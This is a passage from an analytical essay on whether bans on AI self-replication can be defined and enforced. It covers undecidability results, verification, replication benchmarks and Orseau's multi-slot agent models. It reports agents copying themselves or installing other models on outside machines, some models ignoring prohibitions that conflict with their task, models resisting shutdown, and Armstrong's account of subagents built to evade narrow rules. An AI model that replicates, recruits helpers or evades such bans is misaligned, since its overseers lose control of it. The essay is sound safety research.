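*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) proves that no detector can correctly decide whether every program is a computer virus. Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose that a detector D can tell from any program's text whether it is a virus. Cohen's program runs D on itself. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is a virus.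 D is therefore wrong about this program in both cases.

Cohen used the same trick to show that no procedure can always determine whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Suppose each version runs the procedure on the pair. If the procedure returns "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically. A ban on altered copies would need such a procedure if it relied on testing whether a new program behaves like the original.

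Watching what programs do, instead of reading their text, raises a similar difficulty. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, counts as a virus by Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself, although programmers do this routinely. It spreads only when it receives particular inputs, so predicting the spread requires judging those inputs, which is the original problem again.

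### The extension to AI

The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no procedure answers this for every program and input. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies Turing's result to the question of whether a program will harm people.

The proof uses a program that takes any other program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then does something harmful. This program causes harm only if T stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given program causes harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. If we replace the harmful action with starting a copy, the same argument covers descendants. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) makes the argument for viruses. T might infect something before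 it stops, which would break the argument, so Evans first redirects everything T writes to temporary files.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They assume that the machine can simulate any program on any input and that its language includes an explicitly harmful operation. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

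The objection seems right. A program that simulates any code a user types in and only displays the result never deletes a file, because the simulated code cannot reach the disk. The ability to simulate any program makes an action unpredictable only if the simulated code can trigger that action.

This reply works less well for a ban on descendants than for a ban on deleting files. If a simulated run of a program counts as a run, as it does for Chalmers and Kosoy, then a program that can simulate any other program can run a copy of the AI without any special operation. It needs only the AI's code as input and enough memory and time.

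Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to busy beavers, the machines that write the most symbols before stopping among simple machines with a given number of states. One machine with five working states writes 4,098 symbols and takes 47,176,870 steps. They argue that if machines this small are so hard to analyse, a superintelligence must be harder still. But busy beavers are extreme cases by definition, and a designer can look for a program that is easy to analyse.

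### Accepting false alarms

If a detector returns "virus" for Cohen's contradictory program, the program does nothing, so the detector has rejected a harmless program. Cohen's proof does not show that a cautious detector must make any worse mistake than this. All the theorems above are compatible with a checker that never accepts a bad program but sometimes rejects a good one.

Such a checker can look for something much simpler than copying. It might reject any program that contains an instruction to write a file, start a process or run code supplied as input. In a suitably restricted language, this check only requires reading the program's text, so it always finishes. But it would also reject compilers, web browsers and most other useful software. Cohen also considered tolerating false alarms, along with some missed viruses, but a strict ban could tolerate only the false alarms.

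Every cautious checker can be improved. Each one wrongly rejects some contradictory program, which a designer can add to a list of exceptions, but the improved checker then wrongly rejects a different contradictory program.

An example from Spinellis illustrates how much less work a detector can do if false alarms are allowed. A known virus carries a logical formula and changes with each generation. Each generation tries the next combination of true and false for the formula's variables. With two variables there are four combinations, so after four generations the virus has recorded whether any of them makes the formula true.

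To decide whether the virus could ever produce a version that records a success, a detector has to find out whether the formula can be true. Nobody has found a fast method for this problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of other hard problems. A detector that flags everything of the same general form, including versions the virus could never produce, needs only time proportional to the program's length.

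### Limited memory and time

The theorems assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Evans points out that the halting problem is therefore solvable in principle for real machines. A machine's configuration is its complete state at one moment, including everything that affects its next step. If three bits are enough to record the configuration, there are 2³ = 8 possibilities. In eight steps the machine passes through nine configurations, counting the first, so it must repeat one. If it receives no input, it will then repeat the same loop forever, so if it has not started a copy by this point, it never will.

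Each extra bit doubles the number of configurations:

| Memory | Configurations |
|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8 |
| 20 bits | about 1 million |
| 300 bits | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 1 kilobyte (8,192 bits) | about 10²⁴⁶⁶ |

A machine with 300 bits of memory already has more possible configurations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid visiting every configuration, but they work well only for certain programs. If the machine receives input, the checker also has to follow every possible input. A machine connected to the internet can use memory on other machines.

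Setting a time limit is often easier. A checker can find out whether a program starts a copy within a million steps by running it for a million steps in a sealed simulation. However, the checker has to supply the inputs the program would really receive, and fully simulating a candidate AI means running that AI.

Cohen's trick also limits how fast an exact checker can be. If the checker were always right and much faster than the programs it checks, a program could run it on itself and still have time to do the opposite of the checker's result. So a checker that is always right about programs that finish within some time limit must sometimes take roughly as long as that limit.

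### Programs that come with a proof

A designer can also require whoever supplies a program to prove that it never creates a descendant. A simple checker verifies the proof line by line, and the program may run only if the proof is valid. Some harmless programs will have no proof, or none that anyone can find, and the checker will reject them. Cohen's trick does not defeat this rule. A program that spreads exactly when the checker accepts it cannot have a valid proof that it never spreads, so the checker rejects it.

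Engineers already prove properties of programs in safety-critical areas such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this but argue that the method cannot extend to a superintelligence, because it would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Neither feature rules out a proof. Many programs in general-purpose languages are easy to verify, even though nobody can verify some others, and a proof can cover all inputs at once. For example, a program with no means of writing a file will not write one, whatever input it receives.

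Today's AI systems pose a more practical problem, because a large neural network has billions of weights that nobody chose to make proofs easier. A designer might do better to prove properties of the ordinary software that carries out the network's decisions. An AI that has to prove things about programs that reason as it does faces a further difficulty from Löb's theorem.

### Checking one AI and checking everything it runs

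A designer has to check only one AI, and none of these theorems prevents a designer from building an AI that never creates a descendant and proving that it never will. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude in *Impossibility Results in AI* that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. They do rule out a guarantee that must cover every program, but not a guarantee for a particular program that the designer has chosen. For example, a program that adds two numbers and stops will certainly not create a descendant, though it is far simpler than a useful AI.

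The theorems matter more for the AI's own check, because an AI that writes and runs software may encounter almost any program. No check it makes in advance can approve every harmless program and reject all the others. The AI could instead start every program and block any attempt to create a descendant as it happens. This works only if the attempt involves a step the AI can recognise, such as a request to start a new process. Creating a copy inside a simulation may involve no such step.

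An AI under a strict ban will therefore have to refuse some harmless programs. This would hardly limit an AI that schedules trains, since it could work in a narrow language in which every program is easy to check. An AI that develops software for other people would have to turn down much of its work.

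## What counts as a descendant: exact copies, altered copies and other helpers

Even a designer who could always tell whether a machine was running a given program would have to decide which programs to forbid. An AI might start its own program with one line changed, train a different model to do its job, or pay a person to do it. Most definitions come from people who wanted to warn governments or to measure what AI systems can do, and the definitions differ on many of these cases.

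### Definitions in red lines and evaluations

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) published the Beijing statement as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its first red line is that no AI should be able to make exact copies of itself or build AIs of similar or greater ability unless humans approve and assist. IDAIS lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the signatories.

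The wording rules out the ability to copy as well as the act, so an AI that could copy itself but never did would still violate it. Under the statement, developers should also show that their systems stay within the red lines, for instance by mathematical proof, but a proof would need a definition of "similar" abilities, which the statement lacks. An AI could build a system slightly weaker than itself, which could then build another slightly weaker one. It could also build a thousand weak systems that together achieve more than it can alone.

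Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan wanted a criterion they could test, so in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) they looked for a separate, running copy with the same functionality. Their later study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, gives reasons for these conditions: a replica with the same functionality can replicate in turn, and a separate one survives when the original stops. The group tested mostly models whose weights anyone can download, because a "copy" that relies on OpenAI's servers would stop working when OpenAI switched them off.

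*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, counts an AI as replicating only if it reproduces, without human supervision, its weights, its application code and the software needed to run them on other machines. A second copy on the same machine therefore does not count. Pan and colleagues did count such a copy, and told their systems to replicate "on the local device".

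Other groups define self-replication differently. *SOCK*, a set of tests for self-replication (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), uses a scale from 0 to 5 whose lowest level is copying a file, even if it is never run. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, restricts the term to models that copy themselves without being explicitly prompted to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counts a replication as successful once the new AI responds to requests, whether or not it could replicate again.

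### What the tests measured

| Study | What counted | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A separate running copy, on request | 2 | 5 and 9 of 10 trials |
| *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* | The same | 32 | 11 systems succeeded |
| Raizada and colleagues | Five tasks, from copying a file to placing a copy in a neighbouring container | 8 | 26 of 40 model-task pairs |
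| UK AISI | 11 component skills, such as buying computing power | Leading models | Best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025 |
| Liu and colleagues | A new instance of the AI's own service, without a request to copy itself | 21 | 18 launched one in at least one trial |
| Air and colleagues | A responding AI on another machine, on request | 10 | Up to 33% with the AI's own weights, up to 81% with another model's |

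These percentages measure different things. One of the SOCK tasks accepts a new process that runs any harmless command, so a model can pass it without copying any part of itself. UK AISI's test covers the separate skills that replication would need. UK AISI argues that a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate, but does not claim that a model that can do them all will succeed at replicating.

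Liu and colleagues told each AI to keep a service available while an automated process kept shutting down its instances. They counted starting another instance in the same deployment (the managed group being shut down) as replication. By that criterion, 18 of the 21 model variants replicated, but only 7 ever completed the full task of moving the service to a separate deployment. Neither criterion quite matches the report's own definition, because the test included proprietary models such as GPT-4o, whose weights the agent could not copy.

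An earlier study from the same laboratory shows why a count of replications can mislead. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to keep an online service fast as demand changed. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both launched new instances in all ten trials. Claude launched an average of two per trial and never more than the task needed, while Qwen launched an average of 6.6 and exceeded the need every time. Zhang and colleagues rate Qwen as far riskier, which makes sense for someone running a data centre, but both models would have broken a strict ban on launching new instances in every trial.

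Zhang and colleagues also repeated the task with an instruction not to use the cluster's resources. This instruction conflicted with the goal of keeping the service fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from launching instances in every trial to launching none, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from launching them in 90% of trials to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still launched instances in every trial. A prohibition in the instructions therefore has no effect on some models when it conflicts with the task.

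The newest results, from Air and colleagues, raise a problem of definition. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Neither could obtain its own weights, so both installed an open model from the Qwen family. This is not self-replication under the Fudan definition, because the new AI is a different model. The Beijing statement covers it only if Qwen's abilities are similar to those of the model that installed it. Yet installing a different model would still give an AI a helper outside its owners' reach.

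Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, installed its own weights in 33% of runs. Success rates also rose quickly between generations. Claude Opus 4 had a 6% success rate in the same test, and Opus 4.6 came out nine months later, so the older figures in the table are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Altered copies

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) classifies, by what the child inherits, the ways a language model could reproduce. A copied weight file passes on everything exactly. If the parent trains the copy further, the child inherits the weights but may behave differently. If the parent instead trains a new model on its own outputs, the child inherits only part of what the parent knows. In Hintze's experiment with this last method, the child almost perfectly learned the instructions for producing another child, but learned only some of the parent's other knowledge.

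Hintze also bred tiny language models that do nothing except reproduce. Each one outputs the text of the program that makes the next model. In one family, "ever" changed to "evs." in a comment, a part of the program that the computer ignores. All twenty offspring of the altered model inherited the change and worked as before. A ban on exact copies would not cover any of them, but the Fudan definition would, since they function the same way. That definition would not cover a taught child that has less knowledge than its parent.

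A large model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the programs that started these families. It shares no weights with the tiny models and is vastly more capable, so none of the three main definitions would count the tiny models as its replicas, even though they can reproduce. Whether they serve its goals depends on why it wrote them, which an observer could not tell from the code alone. In this case, a researcher had asked for them. The model wrote all of these programs while working as a coding assistant, but when Hintze requested one from it directly, the provider's content filter blocked the request.

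### Armstrong's case against definitions

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong calls it almost impossible to define a subagent. A corporation might be one, although it consists of people and contracts. A thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate might also be one. An employee or a person the AI has seduced can serve its goals. A meme, an idea that spreads from person to person, might turn much of humanity into the AI's helpers.

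Some of these cases would not count if the ban covered only creating agents and not recruiting them, because the employee existed before the AI did. But a recruited helper can be as useful as a new one, and an AI under this ban could still recruit any other AI that was already running.

The best definition of a subagent Armstrong had found was a reactive intelligence with planning abilities. This excludes a meteor heading for Earth, because it doesn't change course when somebody tries to stop it. Armstrong objects that an AI forbidden to create subagents, so defined, would build helpers that are not "reactive" in whatever sense the definition uses.

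In a later note, Armstrong gives an example of how this could happen. Suppose the designers try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI's influence end if the AI stops. They expect this to work because an independent subagent would break the rule by carrying on after the AI stopped. But the AI can create powerful subagents that reverse their earlier influence if anyone destroys the AI. This satisfies the rule, and the subagents can do as they like for as long as the AI survives.

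The argument applies when an AI has a strong reason to want helpers and the definition is slightly too narrow. It is weaker against a definition that is deliberately much too broad. If an AI may not start any process or write any file, whatever the rule narrowly permits is of little use as a machine helper. But the AI must then refuse much harmless work, just as a cautious program checker rejects some safe programs. A broad rule is also harder to apply to human helpers, because an AI that may talk to people at all can ask them for help, and no obvious line separates a request from recruitment.

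One commenter on Armstrong's first note thought it would be easier to ban only the creation of other superintelligences. The Beijing statement's clause about similar or greater abilities takes a comparable approach. Armstrong asked the commenter how anyone would do this, and the commenter suggested making the AI ask permission before doing anything new.

### The robot and the hundred doors

Even if no sharp definition works, agency might come in degrees. Armstrong describes an AI, Clippy, that wants a paperclip hidden behind one of a hundred doors. Opening any door permanently seals the others. Clippy is about to go to sleep, but it can program a simple robot to fetch the paperclip. The robot has a sound recorder, and a few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, somebody will announce the right door.

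The robot succeeds 1% of the time if it ignores the announcement and picks a door at random, and 100% of the time if it processes the announcement. The difference shows that the robot is using information that Clippy did not have when it wrote the program.

A robot that can tell only whether the door's number is odd or even has 50 doors left to choose from, so its chance of picking the right one is 2%. If it also learns whether the number is above 50, 25 doors are left and its chance is 4%. Each further yes-or-no fact roughly halves the number of doors, and seven such facts are always enough to identify one door in a hundred.

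Armstrong suggests fixing the bottom of the scale with actions prepared in advance, such as a random choice, and the top with Clippy moving into the robot and controlling it fully. If p is the robot's chance of success, a simple version of the scale would be

score = (p − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀),

where p₀ is the chance with prepared actions and p₁ the chance under Clippy's full control. Here p₀ is 0.01 and p₁ is 1. The robot that hears only "odd" or "even" scores about 0.01, and one that narrows the choice to two doors scores about 0.49.

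A guard who tries to stop the robot makes the task harder. With a neutron bomb, the robot can kill the guard without knowing where they are. With a cannon, it has to find the guard first. With neither weapon, it has to talk to the guard and bargain with or trick them. All three robots might succeed equally often while processing very different amounts of information, so a fair comparison has to give them the same equipment.

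The scale also depends heavily on the task. A voice-operated switch could score 1 in the version without a guard, though nobody would call it a dangerous agent. Any cut-off would invite the evasion Armstrong describes. If the limit were 0.5, Clippy could build robots that score 0.49. If the task allowed repeated attempts, ten such robots, each with an independent 50% chance, would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. Armstrong expected the idea to fail "without something more".

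### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. This definition does not depend on how well the system performs. The paper turns it into an algorithm for finding agents from data about causes and effects.

The doors also illustrate the definition. Suppose somebody rewires them so that pushing the handle of one door opens the next one along. A robot with the fixed rule "push the handle of the door you hear" would then fail every time. It processed information and had a perfect score before the change, but it does not adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. A robot that learned of the rewiring and pushed a different handle would be an agent. The fixed-rule robot and its maker, Clippy, also count as an agent when taken together,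 because Clippy would have written a different rule if it had known about the wiring.

Among Armstrong's cases, this definition counts a corporation as an agent if it would change its methods when they stopped making money, and an employee for similar reasons. A meme does not adapt in this way, although the people who spread it might. The definition also fits the reason for fearing descendants, which is that they could get around people's attempts to stop them. But it identifies agents in general, so a ban would still have to specify which ones the AI created and whose goals they serve. An AI could also avoid such a ban by building machines that follow fixed rules and doing all their planning in advance.

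*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points to a problem in the formal version. The algorithm needs a causal model with extra "mechanism" variables, which describe how the ordinary variables get their values, but nothing defines which variables are mechanisms. One can draw essentially the same model with or without them, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one of the drawings. The algorithm also assumes that some variables represent agents' utilities. The paper avoids the first problem by defining a graded measure on ordinary causal models. That problem would be serious for a ban if the AI drew the model itself, because it could choose a drawing in which its helper was not an agent.

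### When two AIs are the same one

A rule against creating another AI also needs a way to tell one AI from another. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on recognising an AI's character, reports six definitions of an AI's self: its weights, a single instance, the collective, a lineage, a character, or a model together with the system around it. If the self is a single instance, every new chat creates an AI, but if it is the collective of all instances, a new chat only enlarges an existing AI. Laurent Orseau's formal models of agents that can be copied require a similar choice.

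*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes David Chalmers's proposal that the individual in a conversation with an AI is a thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. A virtual instance is one model's run of a conversation, whichever machines carry it out. Chalmers rejects the model as the individual, partly because a model is an abstract object that need not run anywhere and does not change during a conversation. Hardware is not a natural candidate either, since no single machine corresponds to one conversation. He prefers the thread to a single virtual instance because some products switch between models during a conversation, and if each instance were an individual, every switch would bring in a new one.

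Under the virtual-instance view, a ban on new individuals would forbid a routine switch from a fast model to one that reasons for longer. The thread view would allow the switch, but it would also allow an AI to hand its conversation to a far more powerful successor, because no new individual would have come into being.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose counting agents by their goals to decide which AI the law should hold responsible when something goes wrong. They compare AIs to twins. The law should treat the twins as two agents if each cares only about herself, because punishing one does not deter the other, but it has to treat them as one if both are happy whenever either gets what she wants.

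This may work for liability, but it is the wrong way to count agents for an avoidance constraint. A ban on creating other agents would cover a copy that had its own goals and might refuse to cooperate, but not a copy that shared all of its parent's goals, because that copy would be part of the same agent as its parent.

Arbel and colleagues point out that copying the weights may not be enough to copy the agent, which may also include memories, a conversation or a team of subagents. An AI may also care about doing a job itself, in which case it has no reason to regard a copy's success as its own. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models resisted shutdown more often after being told that the machine held their only copy, and take this as a sign that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. Such a model would have an additional motive to make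 copies.

An AI can also change gradually. If its weights, instructions and memories are replaced one at a time, it may end up with nothing from the original, even though no single step looks like creating a successor. Armstrong considered giving AIs an identity by imposing the restrictions that gave humans theirs, such as having one body that is hard to copy. He doubted that the identity would stay stable once the restrictions were gone.

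Some researchers avoid counting individuals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that one could tie each individual to a piece of hardware, but the same hardware can run several models. An alternative is to estimate the total amount of computation. A designer could similarly limit the computation used by an AI and everything it starts, without deciding how many AIs that includes. This would limit the size of the AI's descendants but not prevent them, and someone would still have to work out which computation the AI had started.

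### What the definitions would forbid in ordinary use

Many products already launch more AI instances as part of their normal work. Arbel and colleagues mention Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 subagents on a complex task. The table applies four definitions to ordinary cases in which an AI acts without a person's help. The last column is for a hypothetical ban on creating any agent in Kenton's sense. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions' wording.

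| What the AI does | Beijing statement | Fudan definition | Shanghai definition | Any agent in Kenton's sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts subagents that use its own model on the provider's servers | Forbidden | Allowed, since they depend on those servers | Allowed, since no weights move | Forbidden |
| Passes simple steps to a new instance of a much weaker model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if the instance would adapt |
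| Starts complete copies of itself on other machines when demand rises | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Backs up its own weights without running them | Probably forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trains a small program to sort photographs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on whether retraining counts as adapting |
| Hires a person | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless recruiting counts as creating |

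The Fudan and Shanghai definitions would interfere least with these products, because most subagents run on a company's servers and stop when the company switches them off. These definitions suit a designer whose main worry is an AI that escapes. But they would allow an AI to run any number of helpers inside the company, and it might use them to get around a limit on its own actions. A ban on every agent in Kenton's sense would rule out such helpers, but it would also forbid the swarm altogether.

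The Beijing statement's exception for human approval and assistance could permit such products, depending on how much approval it requires. Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030, in which a phone assistant offers to speed up its owner's internet connection. The owner taps "Yes", and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. On a strict reading, the assistant has crossed the red line, because the owner approved a faster connection without knowing about the copies. On a looser reading, one tap could authorise any number of copies, and the copies that those copies make. The assistant could ask before starting each one, but an owner who received seventeen requests would probably stop reading them.

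## What an ideal agent does when it can be copied or moved

Whether an AI has a reason to copy itself depends partly on which later experiences it counts as its own. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau asked how anyone could identify an AI as a single entity if it can duplicate itself and spread over many computers and robots. *The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) presents a mathematical model of agents whose environment can copy, move and delete them. A companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, proves what several such agents would choose in two thought experiments.

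The agents are ideal in that they have unlimited computing power and always take the action with the highest expected reward. They are variants of Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which starts without a description of its environment. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more initial weight to those that a short program can describe, and drops those that its experience contradicts. A related agent, AIMU, starts with a correct description of its environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but it is simple enough for researchers to prove things about its choices.

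These agents value a reward less the later it comes, multiplying it by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

### Slots and copy sets

A slot is a memory location that is empty or holds one running agent. One can think of it as a computer or a robot's body. Everything outside the slots belongs to the environment, which also determines what happens to the agents in them.

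At each step, every occupied slot has a copy set, which lists the slots that will hold a copy of its agent. If the agent in slot 4 has the copy set {4}, it stays there. If the set is {9}, it moves to slot 9, and if the set is {4, 9}, both slots hold a copy. If the set is empty, the agent is deleted. An agent stays in slot 4 only if the environment copies it from slot 4 to slot 4. No slot can receive copies of two agents at once.

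Every time step has the same four stages:

1. Each agent chooses an action, based on what it has done and observed so far.
2. The environment receives the actions, labelled with slot numbers, and chooses the copy sets.
3. The environment makes all the copies at once and empties every slot that appears in no copy set.
4. The environment sends an observation, which includes a reward, to each occupied slot.

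Since observations come last, two copies that are identical after the third stage can already differ after the fourth.

Only the environment can copy an agent. It may do so in response to the agent's action, without reading what the slot contains. The agent does not see its slot number, the copy sets or the other agents' actions. For his results, Orseau also assumes that what happens to an agent depends only on its own history and on the slot numbers involved, so two copies cannot affect each other after they separate.

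### Which future counts as the agent's own

Maximising future reward is a clear goal for an agent that always stays in one slot, because it has a single stream of future rewards. But an agent that might be in two slots tomorrow needs a rule for combining two streams. Orseau lists nine possible rules. For example, the agent could count only the rewards of its first copy, only those of its worst-off copies, or those of every agent that shares an ancestor with it. He studies three of the rules in detail.

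The copy-centred agent takes an average over all its copies. If it knows which slot it is in and an action will certainly produce n copies, the value of that action is

V = (1/n) · Σⱼ (rⱼ + γVⱼ),

where rⱼ is the next reward of copy j and Vⱼ is the value of everything that happens to copy j afterwards. Adding the copies' rewards instead can give an infinite total. If the number of copies doubles at every step and γ is 0.9, the discounted total for each step is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times the one before, and an agent cannot compare two actions that are both infinitely good. Orseau calls the choice of equal weights arbitrary.

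In the slides for a talk on both papers, also called *The Multi-Slot Framework* (2014), he gives two interpretations of the average, both with the same formula. The agent may care about all its copies equally, or it may expect to become one of them without knowing which.

The static slot-centred agent counts only the rewards that arrive in one slot, and only while it has occupied that slot without interruption. Orseau compares the slot to the only bank account whose balance the agent tries to increase. Copies of this agent in other slots would be centred on the same slot.

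The dynamic slot-centred agent counts the rewards in whichever slot it occupies now, so it has to estimate which slot that is. Suppose the environment duplicates an agent from slot 4 into slots 4 and 9, and both copies see the same thing. Neither copy can tell which slot it is in, so each will try to maximize the average of the two slots' rewards. The original aims to maximize the rewards in slot 4, but it has to plan on the assumption that its later self in slot 4 will act partly for slot 9, because Orseau requires all his agents to predict their own future actions correctly.

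He calls the copy-centred agent a "contentist", because its identity depends on the contents of its memory, and a slot-centred agent a "locationist".

### Moving by cut and paste

The experiments come from a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A machine scans a traveller's body while taking it apart, sends the information to Mars and builds an identical body there. The puzzle is whether the traveller has gone to Mars or has died and been replaced. Orseau turns this into a question about choices by offering an agent a reward that only the agent at the destination will receive. If the first agent refuses the offer however large the reward is, it does not count the one at the destination as itself.

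At each step of the first experiment, the agent can stay in its slot and receive a reward R′, or let the environment move it to the next slot, where it receives R. There is never more than one agent. Let R be 1, R′ be 0.5 and γ be 0.9.

For the copy-centred agent, always moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and always staying is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so it moves. Orseau proves that it moves whenever R is greater than R′, since the slot number makes no difference to it.

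For either slot-centred agent, staying is worth 5 and moving is worth 0, because its old slot will be empty. It would therefore stay even if R were a million. The proof for the dynamic agent requires R′ to be above zero. If staying were also worth 0, the two actions would have equal value and only the tie-breaking rule would keep the agent in place.

AIXI has no concept of slots, but it can still act in this environment. Orseau shows that it takes whichever action gives more reward once its experience has made all the rival explanations of its history unlikely enough. In the example, no rival explanation can predict a total reward above 10, and moving gives 0.5 more than staying. Once the rivals' combined weight is less than a twentieth of the correct explanation's, they can contribute less than 0.5, so AIXI moves.

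### Copying first and deleting afterwards

As in the first experiment, staying gives the agent reward R′. The other action makes the environment duplicate the agent. The new copy receives R and continues, while the one left in the old slot receives nothing and disappears at the next step, whatever it does.

The copy-centred agent gives each of the two copies a weight of one half. If V is the value of always choosing to copy, then with R = 1 and γ = 0.9,

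V = ½(1 + 0.9V) + ½ · 0,

which gives V = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Never copying is still worth 5, so the agent refuses. In general it accepts only if

R > R′ · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, R must be more than 11 times R′, so here R would have to exceed 5.5. With γ = 0.99, R must be more than 101 times R′.

The factor is this large because each round of copying halves the weight of everything after it. The agent values a life of repeated copying the same as a life in which it has a 50% chance of surviving each step. After two steps, however, both experiments leave one agent in a new slot and none in the old one. The difference is that in one experiment, two agents briefly exist at the same time. In Orseau's slides, the cut-and-paste procedure for robots stops all processes, transfers the memory and erases the original before the second robot starts. A designer who wants a copy-centred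 AI to accept a move to new hardware therefore has good reason to pause it first.

The dynamic slot-centred agent again refuses to copy itself, no matter what it is offered, provided that R′ is above zero. If it copied itself, its own slot would get one reward of 0 and then nothing.

With suitable experience, AIXI copies whenever R is greater than R′, as in the first experiment. Each time, the instance left behind sees an unexpected reward of 0, takes one more action and disappears, so it passes nothing on. After ten rounds of copying, the one remaining instance remembers ten rewards of 1 and has no sign that anything was ever deleted. Orseau calls this a kind of "anthropic effect", in which the agent that makes the next choice is always one that survived the earlier ones.

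| Agent | Cut and paste: move or stay | Copy then delete: copy or stay |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred AIMU | Moves (10 against 5) | Stays (0.91 against 5) |
| Slot-centred AIMU | Stays (0 against 5) | Stays (0 against 5) |
| AIXI, after suitable experience | Moves | Copies |

The AIXI result implies that deleting copies will not discourage copying if the rewarded copy is the one that survives. An AIXI-like learner would learn nothing from the deletions, because no surviving instance has experienced one. The designer would have to reduce the survivors' reward.

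### Agents that learn where they are

The first two rows of the table are for agents that know the environment. One can also give AIXI a copy-centred or a slot-centred value function. Orseau expects this to change little if the agent considers all computable environments, since it cannot learn from its observations that copies exist. He therefore has the agent consider only environments that work like the second experiment, but it does not know which slot it will occupy if it stays, or which slots the doomed and rewarded copies will go to.

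With this knowledge, the copy-centred AIXI behaves exactly like the copy-centred AIMU, because slot numbers do not affect its values. For the static slot-centred AIXI, Orseau proves that if R equals R′ and somebody forces the agent to follow a fixed pattern of actions for long enough, it continues the pattern forever once released.

To see why, suppose the pattern is never to copy. The agent counts only environments in which it has been in its favourite slot all along. After a long time, nearly all the environments that still fit are ones where refusing to copy keeps it there. In some of these, copying would put the rewarded copy in a different slot, which is worth nothing to the agent. In the rest, copying is no better than refusing. The agent therefore keeps refusing. By the same reasoning, if the pattern is always to copy, it keeps copying.

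Orseau's slides include a human version of the problem. You are offered a procedure in which a machine duplicates you while you sleep. One copy wakes in a blue room and receives $100,000, and the other wakes in a red room and is painlessly killed. Most people would presumably hesitate. The question is whether you would accept if you had already been forced through the procedure on a thousand nights, without the money, and had woken in the blue room every morning.

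The habit result is the closest these papers come to a way of training an agent not to copy itself, but it doesn't give a designer much to rely on. Orseau proves it only for equal rewards. The agent may avoid copying only because of a single unlikely environment in which copying goes wrong, so a large enough bonus for copying could outweigh that risk. A developer who moved an AI from server to server throughout its training would also give it the opposite habit.

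### Writing the ban in terms of slots

Orseau's framework makes one kind of ban on copying easy to write, although he was not trying to prevent copying. Under this ban, an agent may take an action only if there is no chance that its copy set will then contain more than one slot. This permits staying, moving by cut and paste, and deletion. It forbids the copying step in the second experiment, even though one of the two copies will soon be gone. Attribution is also simple, because one can compare the copy sets that would follow from different actions.

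AIMU could follow this rule because it knows how the environment responds to each action, but AIXI could not, because it lacks that knowledge. Suppose two environments send an agent the same observations, but one also puts a silent copy of it in a distant slot whenever it acts. The original's history is the same in both, so it can never learn which one it is in. An agent that considers all computable environments, as AIXI does, will always give some weight to those that make such copies, so a rule that requires zero risk of a copy would forbid every action.

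*The Multi-slot Framework* describes an extreme case, which Orseau calls the universal environment. Every agent is duplicated at every step, and one of the two then observes 0 while the other observes 1. After ten steps there are 1,024 agents, and each has seen a different one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten observations. To any one agent, the observations look like a series of coin tosses, so it has no evidence that it was ever duplicated.

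An agent under such a ban would therefore need information about copies that its ordinary experience doesn't provide. Designers could restrict the environments it considers, as Orseau did, or add a trustworthy report of the copy sets to its observations.

### Averaging removes one reason to copy

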